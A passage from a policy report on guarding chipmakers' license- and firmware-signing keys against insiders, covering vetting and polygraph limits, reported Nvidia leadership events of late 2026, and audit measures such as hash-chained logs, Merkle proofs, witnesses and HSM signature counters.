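Vetting also can't stop an engineer's own government from pressuring them. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and organizations to support state intelligence work. An engineer in Shanghai with a spotless record could still receive an order they can't safely refuse. The fair response is to restrict what anyone in the Shanghai office can sign, whatever their nationality.

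### Does screening catch the right people?

Criminal records are a poor guide to who will steal from an employer. The ACFE's surveys have repeatedly found that close to nine in ten people who committed fraud at work had never been charged with fraud before. Fingerprint checks keep out known offenders but would have cleared nearly all of these people.

The best worked example of screening is in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), in which a committee of the US National Academies imagined giving polygraph tests to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed that the test would rate a randomly chosen spy as more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 percent of the time. The committee thought real screening was probably less accurate. The examiner can choose how suspicious a result has to be before someone fails.

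| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient, to spare loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the strict setting, only one in 201 people who fail is a spy. The lenient setting raises that to about one in 20, but most of the spies pass. The committee concluded that neither setting was acceptable for screening staff at the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

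The same problem affects any test for something rare. Suppose a chipmaker screens 200 people, one of them corrupt, with a test as good as the strict one. About 32 honest people would fail, and the corrupt one would still have a 20 percent chance of passing. That might be tolerable if failing led only to a closer look, but not if it ended careers. A polygraph also can't identify someone who would take a bribe but hasn't yet been offered one, because that person has nothing to lie about.

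Some spies have passed polygraph tests. Ames passed the CIA's in 1986 and 1991 while working for Moscow, and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed one in 1994. But Harold Nicholson of the CIA did badly on routine polygraphs in 1995, which helped investigators catch him. Some people also confess when they expect a test to expose them, so a polygraph can be useful even if it measures lying poorly.

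Most of the American spies whom Herbig and Wiskoff studied held a clearance, so they had already passed a background check. This is weak evidence against screening, because only people with access to secrets have much to sell, and nobody can count the people whom screening rejected or deterred. But a single check at hiring seems inadequate, because most known spies seem to have decided to spy after they got access. Herbig and Wiskoff found that about a quarter had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce, in the months before.

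Sometimes background checks are not done properly. The Justice Department accused USIS, a company that investigated clearance applicants for the government, of passing on at least 665,000 files between 2008 and 2012 without completing the required quality review. USIS gave up at least $30 million in payments to settle the case in 2015. The company was paid for each completed file, which gave it an incentive to rush, so a chipmaker that hires a screening firm should have someone else repeat a sample of the firm's work.

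There is no better evidence that the power-plant model of vetting works. In August 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, causing damage estimated at more than $100 million. Investigators suspected an insider, but years later they still hadn't publicly identified one. Belgium also screens nuclear workers, so whoever drained the oil had probably passed the screening.

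### Noticing trouble, and helping

Someone has to notice if people change after they are hired. Record searches pick up arrests and unpaid debts but miss much of what colleagues see. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. An Air Force investigation found that supervisors had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need, and that some of them deliberately failed to report all they knew. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

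Debt is the easiest problem for an employer to relieve. Ames first approached the Soviets in 1985, asking for $50,000, because he owed money after a divorce. A confidential loan of that size would cost a chipmaker almost nothing compared with the harm one corrupt approval could do. It wouldn't stop someone who was simply greedy, and Ames went on to collect more than $2 million, but it would remove one common reason to consider a bribe.

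Help of this kind works only if people can ask for it without losing their position. If an employer permanently removes every signer who admits to debt, signers will hide their debts, and a briber may find out before the employer does. A better rule is to suspend signing access for a few weeks on full pay, then restore it unless there is a specific reason not to. An engineer whose family has been threatened also needs a security officer they can call at any hour, a safe place for the family to stay and an assurance that reporting the threat won't count against them.

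Staff should also be able to report bribery approaches without going through their manager, who may be taking bribes. The earlier bribery calculation showed that raising the reporting rate can reduce the risk more than adding signers, so a company has good reason to pay for reports. A $10,000 bonus for each credible report would be cheap, though the company would have to watch for invented ones.

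Nuclear plants again offer a precedent, because NRC rules forbid operators from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, proposed protecting people who report chip export violations from retaliation and paying them 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. However, an engineer who turned down a bribe might have no violation to report and so receive no reward.

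Companies that pass reports to the government may get little in return. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives call that help one-sided. Signers who report an approach and hear nothing back may not report the next one.

### The Nvidia events of November and December 2026

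Private companies in the United States can vet the people who hold signing keys, but less thoroughly than the government vets people with security clearances. They can check criminal records, employment history and references, though the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires written permission before they obtain a report from a background-check company. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen applicants. A company also can't obtain clearances for its staff just because they hold sensitive commercial keys, since clearances are tied to a need for access to classified information. Vetting can also miss someone who is bribed or coerced after being hired, so requiring two people to approve each signature is useful even when both have been screened.

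In a written statement to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Jensen Huang apologized for his affairs but said he had never given Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He said he had not believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset or a spy, and that the government had never given him a defensive briefing about her. Reuters reports that the FBI briefed Nvidia's leadership at least twice on Chinese espionage methods, but it is unclear whether Jensen Huang was present or whether the briefings concerned her.

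Huang had some government vetting. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance*, cites a CNN report that the Energy Department gave him a clearance in 2019 that covered nuclear secrets. By his account, the relationship began in 2024 and continued through 2025. Reports differ on when the clearance ended, but CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) says it ended when he resigned and that nobody had restored it by December 4.

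US rules generally require clearance holders to report close, continuing relationships with foreign nationals. Huang never reported this one (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns*). He testified that his lawyers had advised him not to (Sinkewicz, 2026, *CIA director pressed on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's security clearance, China concerns*). Officials have announced no finding that he broke a disclosure rule. Lawmakers also say he told them in a closed interview that Alice Huang had unmonitored access to his computer at least once (Harrison Dupré), though that doesn't show that she took anything.

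The relationship evidently did not stop Nvidia from acting against Megaspeed. Mollman reports that Huang testified Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after inspections left the impression that Megaspeed didn't want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes in its data centers.

Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang on November 23. Nvidia said that input from senior levels of the US government had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. Mollman points out in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that the company did not name the officials or describe what they had told the board. A committee of independent directors is still investigating.

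Attorney General Todd Blanche said on December 6 that the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia, according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he left open the possibility that new evidence could change this. Reuters' sources say the department based its view on investigations of Megaspeed and Super Micro, to which Nvidia supplied documents and interviews. The department had opened no formal investigation of Huang before his reinstatement, and the sources say it had no information that would have justified a counterintelligence investigation. Blanche's statement therefore deserves weight, but less than the outcome of an investigation into Huang would.

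### Nvidia's new committee and security posts

On November 17, while Huang was away, Nvidia set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Its three members are all directors, and it will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. The company's national security and trade compliance teams report to both the committee and the chief executive.

Nvidia announced three changes to its senior staff on November 30. A new chief compliance officer will report to the chief executive and the board. A new vice president for global intelligence and the existing chief security officer will both report to the chief executive.

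Reporting directly to the chief executive should help a security officer get money and attention, but it helps less if the chief executive is the person who needs checking. The board committee gives staff another way to report concerns, if they can contact its members without asking permission. Nvidia has apparently not said whether the committee or the new officers will oversee firmware signing.

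### Executives who can direct the signers

A chief executive can influence what a company signs without holding a smart card. They can replace the head of the release team, insist on an emergency release or promote an engineer who does as asked. A foreign intelligence service that compromised an executive might get further than one that recruited a signer, and the signers might believe they were following a legitimate business decision.

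Existing vetting rules differ in how they treat senior leaders. Securities fingerprinting rules cover directors and officers, as well as anyone who directly supervises staff handling money. A defense contractor's most senior manager must hold a clearance as high as the company's own. The NRC's rules depend mostly on access, so they may not cover a headquarters executive who never enters the plant unescorted and can't affect its systems. A chip law modeled on the NRC's rules should also cover anyone who can hire, dismiss or give orders to a signer.

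It should also change who decides. A reviewing official employed by the company can refuse an engineer but is unlikely to refuse the chief executive. A government official could refuse the chief executive, but this would give the government leverage over the company. Mollman cites a report that President Trump telephoned a board meeting to argue for Huang's return, so it is reasonable to worry that politicians would use such a power to choose who runs a chipmaker. Executives would need a right of appeal to someone independent of both the company and the government.

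A less drastic option is to limit what an executive can order. Defense contractors can keep some uncleared directors by formally excluding them from classified matters. A chipmaker could similarly bar executives who haven't passed the checks from giving instructions about signing, and require the board committee's consent before anyone dismisses a signer. The chief executive could still run the company, and a signer could refuse an improper order without risking their job.

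## How would an unauthorized signature be noticed?

Any vetting will miss some corrupt or frightened people, so a chipmaker or licensing office also needs a way to notice improper signatures. The prospect of getting caught deters people too, and in the earlier bribery example it worked far better than higher pay.

To catch an unauthorized signature, someone has to compare a complete record of signatures, which the signers can't alter, with what the signers were authorized to sign.

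### A record that nobody can quietly edit

In the simplest tamper-evident log, each entry has a fingerprint (a hash) computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Suppose a licensing office signs 40, 25 and 60 licenses on three days. A toy hash could multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the day's count, divide by 97 and keep the remainder.

- Day 1: 7 × 0 + 40 = 40, so the fingerprint is 40.
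- Day 2: 7 × 40 + 25 = 305, which leaves 14.
- Day 3: 7 × 14 + 60 = 158, which leaves 61.

If an insider later changes the second day's 25 to 20 to hide five licenses, the second fingerprint becomes 9 and the third becomes 26. Anyone who wrote down the original third fingerprint, 61, will see that the record has changed. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find a different set of entries that leads to the same final fingerprint.

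Shops in Austria use the same idea. According to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Security Device in Cash Registers*, every sale since April 2017 has needed an electronic signature that includes part of the previous one.

The log's administrator can still change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint, so the method works only if somebody else has a copy of an earlier fingerprint. A chain is also slow to check, because an auditor has to recalculate all the later fingerprints to confirm one entry.

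A Merkle tree makes checking much faster. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of the results, until a single top fingerprint remains. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) works through a log of 16 records. To confirm one record, an auditor needs only four other fingerprints, which cover the record's neighbor, the next pair, the next group of four and the other half of the log. If these combine with the record to give the top fingerprint, the record is in the log.

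Checking that an entry is in the log takes one more fingerprint each time the log doubles in size, so a log of a million entries requires about 20. Five million chips would use 60 million licenses in a year, and a log of that size requires about 26. A similar calculation proves that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, with nothing removed.

### Independent witnesses

In a split-view attack, a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show auditors the one without the improper entry. The operator would have to prevent auditors from ever comparing top fingerprints with anyone who sees the other log, because a single comparison would expose the difference. But *Fortress* (2026) points out that comparing doesn't help if the messages pass through the operator's own server, which could alter them.

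The usual solution is to have witnesses, which are independent organizations that record the last top fingerprint they saw. A witness signs a new top fingerprint only after checking that the new log extends the old one, and auditors ignore any top fingerprint without enough witness signatures.

With five witnesses and a rule requiring two signatures, the log's operator could show one history to two witnesses and a different history to two others without corrupting anyone. If the rule requires three signatures, any two groups of three share at least one witness, so the operator has to corrupt at least one. If it requires four, the operator has to corrupt at least three, but any two witnesses can stop the log by refusing to sign.

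The witnesses also have to be independent of each other. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the standard settings of Sigsum, a free logging system. These settings rely on three witnesses run by three companies, but all three have the same parent company, which Rudberg acknowledges is a weakness.

Witnesses don't judge what is in the log. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* notes that a witness to a firmware log couldn't tell whether the firmware was legitimate. A log can therefore contain an improper license even when witnesses have checked it, and it doesn't show a signature that nobody logged.

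### Counting signatures

The HSM can help find unlogged signatures by counting the signatures it makes. Suppose the counter for the license key reads 48,210 one Monday and 58,214 the next. The HSM made 10,004 signatures with that key that week, so if the log has only 10,000 new entries, four are missing.

Germany's information security agency, the BSI, similarly requires a cash register's security module to number transactions in sequence and never use a number twice. But the numbers start again at zero when the key changes, so an auditor copying this system would have to record the last number for each key.

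HSM logs often leave signatures out, so companies can't assume they will have a count of them. According to Entrust's *Audit Logging*, the company's nShield HSMs number and sign their log records, but by default they don't record the use of a key for signing. Thales' *Audit Logging General Advice and Recommendations* suggests that it may be prudent to log only the first use of a very heavily used key, if the relevant authority agrees. For a key that signs licenses, the log could then include only one signature out of millions.

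Log storage can also run out. According to Yubico's *Logging and Logs*, the company's small HSM holds 62 log entries and then overwrites the oldest. The owner can turn on a "force audit" setting, which makes the device refuse most commands until someone collects the log. A licensing office should use a setting like this, even though forgetting to collect the log would stop the office from issuing licenses.

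Entrust warns that a sudden shutdown can leave a gap in the record numbering even if the HSM lost no records, so a gap is not always a sign of fraud. Because an insider could exploit this by unplugging the HSM after an improper signature, the office should investigate every crash.

The count also covers only that HSM. If a thief has copied the key, the thief's signatures won't change the counter at all.

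### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, whose department enforces US export controls on chips.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that the group used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge tokens, the signed files that show a mail server that someone has logged in. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it also open government and business accounts.

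Microsoft didn't detect the theft. State Department staff had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on June 16. Victims who hadn't paid for the log couldn't review what the intruders had done, because Microsoft had not collected those records for them.

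Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had considered 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key during its creation. It found no evidence of an insider and thought one unlikely, but it didn't have the logs to establish what had happened. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a system crash. It then found no evidence of such a file, but didn't correct the announcement until March 2024.

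The Cyber Safety Review Board argues that losing a signing key is far more serious when the company doesn't know how it happened, because the company can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness. The board recommends logging all access to signing keys and keeping the logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. Under that recommendation, a chipmaker that used one firmware key for ten years would keep its earliest logs for at least 12 years.

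### Chips that refuse unlogged licenses

Microsoft's servers accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued. The board says that Google avoids this where it can by recording each credential it issues in a database, then checking the database when someone presents the credential. An offline chip can't check a database, but a license can come with proof that it is in the log.

In Sigsum, the signer collects the proof from the log and sends it with the signed file, and the recipient checks it offline. For a log of 60 million licenses, each license would need 1,088 bytes of proof, made up of 26 fingerprints of 32 bytes each and 64-byte signatures from the log and, say, three witnesses.

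If chips were designed to accept only logged licenses, a thief with the license key would have to log each forged license before a properly working chip would accept it, and auditors could find it in the log. Microsoft now runs a public signing log on this principle for several of its own services, and says the method can also cover firmware.

The early Sigsum design takes five to ten minutes to gather the witnesses' signatures. This delay makes no difference to a monthly license that the customer requests in advance. It matters more in Petrie's variant where a chip needs a fresh license every time it starts. If 10,000 B300s waited ten minutes after a power cut, the delay would cost about $12,000 in lost rent.

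Chips that stay offline can rely only on the witnesses listed in their firmware. If somebody corrupts those witnesses, the chips will keep relying on them until the owner installs an update. The chips also receive no notice if an auditor later finds that a logged license was improper. A live check would solve both problems, but data centers without an outside connection couldn't use the chips, and honest customers' chips would stop working if the connection failed for long enough.

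For firmware, the chip's permanent start-up code would have to check for proof that the image's hash is in the log, because an insider could remove any check that was part of the firmware itself. Nobody can change that code in chips already sold, so only future designs could include this check. It would be worth including because an insider could no longer sell one buyer a working private image without leaving its hash in the log. Publishing the hash wouldn't reveal the chipmaker's code.

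### Matching licenses to approvals and chips

Each of Petrie's licenses names a chip and an allowance, so software can check every log entry against two other records. One is the approved request, which should list the same chip and allowance and carry both officials' signatures. The other is a register of every chip the company has made, showing who bought it and whether anyone has reported it missing.

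If an administrator adds 500 chips to a batch after approval, comparing the batch with the approved request will reveal the extra chips. If an official adds 500 smuggled chips to an honest customer's application before approval, the batch will match the request, but the register should show that somebody else bought those chips. The second check works only if officials who approve licenses can't edit the register. A front company that bought its own chips would pass both checks, so the office would still need inspections.

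Banks already have such a service. In September 2016, months after the theft from Bangladesh's central bank, Swift (2016) introduced daily reports that banks can compare with their own records of the messages they sent. Swift's *Daily Validation Reports* explains that fraudsters had been deleting logs and altering records to hide their payments. Swift compiles the reports from its own records, which an insider at the bank can't alter.

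### Who reads the log, and who tests the readers

Swift sends its reports through a separate channel to the bank's payments and compliance teams. A licensing office should likewise have people outside the signing team check for mismatches, because a corrupt signer could explain away their own. An enforcement unit with its own copy of the log would be a good choice, provided it doesn't report to the head of signing. A regulator or an outside auditor should read a chipmaker's firmware log. The HSM's settings need the same separation, and Thales' *Audit Logging* describes a separate audit role that controls which events the device records.

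Sigsum's designers call monitoring "an often overlooked step", and Cloudflare failed for 18 months to notice certificates it should have caught. The office can test the people who read the log with planted forgeries, as it would test the officials who approve applications. A small outside team would have the HSM sign a few licenses for nonexistent chips, without an approved request, and time how long the readers take to report them. The team should also leave an occasional test signature out of the log to see whether anyone notices that the counts differ.

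If the readers catch 20 planted licenses in a row, their miss rate is probably below 14 percent, because readers who missed 14 percent would catch all 20 only 5 percent of the time. They may miss a larger share of real forgeries, which could be harder to spot than planted ones.

A corrupt signer can claim that an improper license was a test. To prevent this, the testers can list their tests in advance, add a long random number to the list so that nobody can guess its contents from its hash, and put the hash in the log. When they reveal the list later, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that nobody has added to it.

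### What a slow audit costs

Suppose an insider signs 30-day licenses for 10,000 smuggled B300s and renews them until somebody notices. The table gives the worst case, in which the insider starts just after a check and the next check catches the fraud.

| | Weekly matching | Yearly audit |
|---|---|---|
| Time until discovery | 7 days | 365 days |
| Batches signed by then | 1 | 13 |
| Last license runs out | Day 30 | Day 390 |
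| Value of the computing | $51.8 million | $673 million |

An insider who started at a random point in the year would sign an average of 6.6 batches, worth about $341 million, before the yearly audit. Software can do the weekly matching, so the extra checks would cost very little by comparison.

Matching daily instead of weekly would not reduce the loss in this example, because nobody can recall a license from an offline chip. The loss is 30 days of computing whether the office finds the fraud on the first day or the seventh. The example also assumes that limits on license numbers stop the insider from signing several months of licenses for the same chip at once.

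The office could avoid even the first month's loss by matching each batch before the witnesses sign the log. If an auditor held one of the required witness keys and refused to sign until the batch matched, the chips would never accept the improper licenses. But the auditor would then be another approver, with the power to stop honest customers' chips.

None of this limits the damage from an improper firmware image, which doesn't expire, but early discovery can still stop the insider from signing another one for the next chip model.

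### After discovery

The office should immediately stop the affected key from signing and have a replacement ready so that honest customers can renew their licenses. Any later attempts to use the old key can then help investigators. After Microsoft canceled its stolen key, it knew that any further use had to be an attack, which helped it trace what the intruders had done.

People outside the signing team should copy the logs, approvals and access records before anyone repairs or resets the equipment. On Entrust's HSMs, for example, upgrading the firmware without first closing the log leaves no final record, so nobody can prove that the log is complete.

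Before blaming a log's operator for a missing entry, investigators should fetch the record again over a secure connection. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) shows that an attacker on the network could replay an old message from an honest log and make it look as if the operator had left out an entry.

The office can then let the improper licenses expire without renewal, while auditors search the log for other licenses involving the same officials or customer. If the unauthorized signature was on firmware, inspectors can use the hash in the log to recognize any copy of the image they find in a data center.
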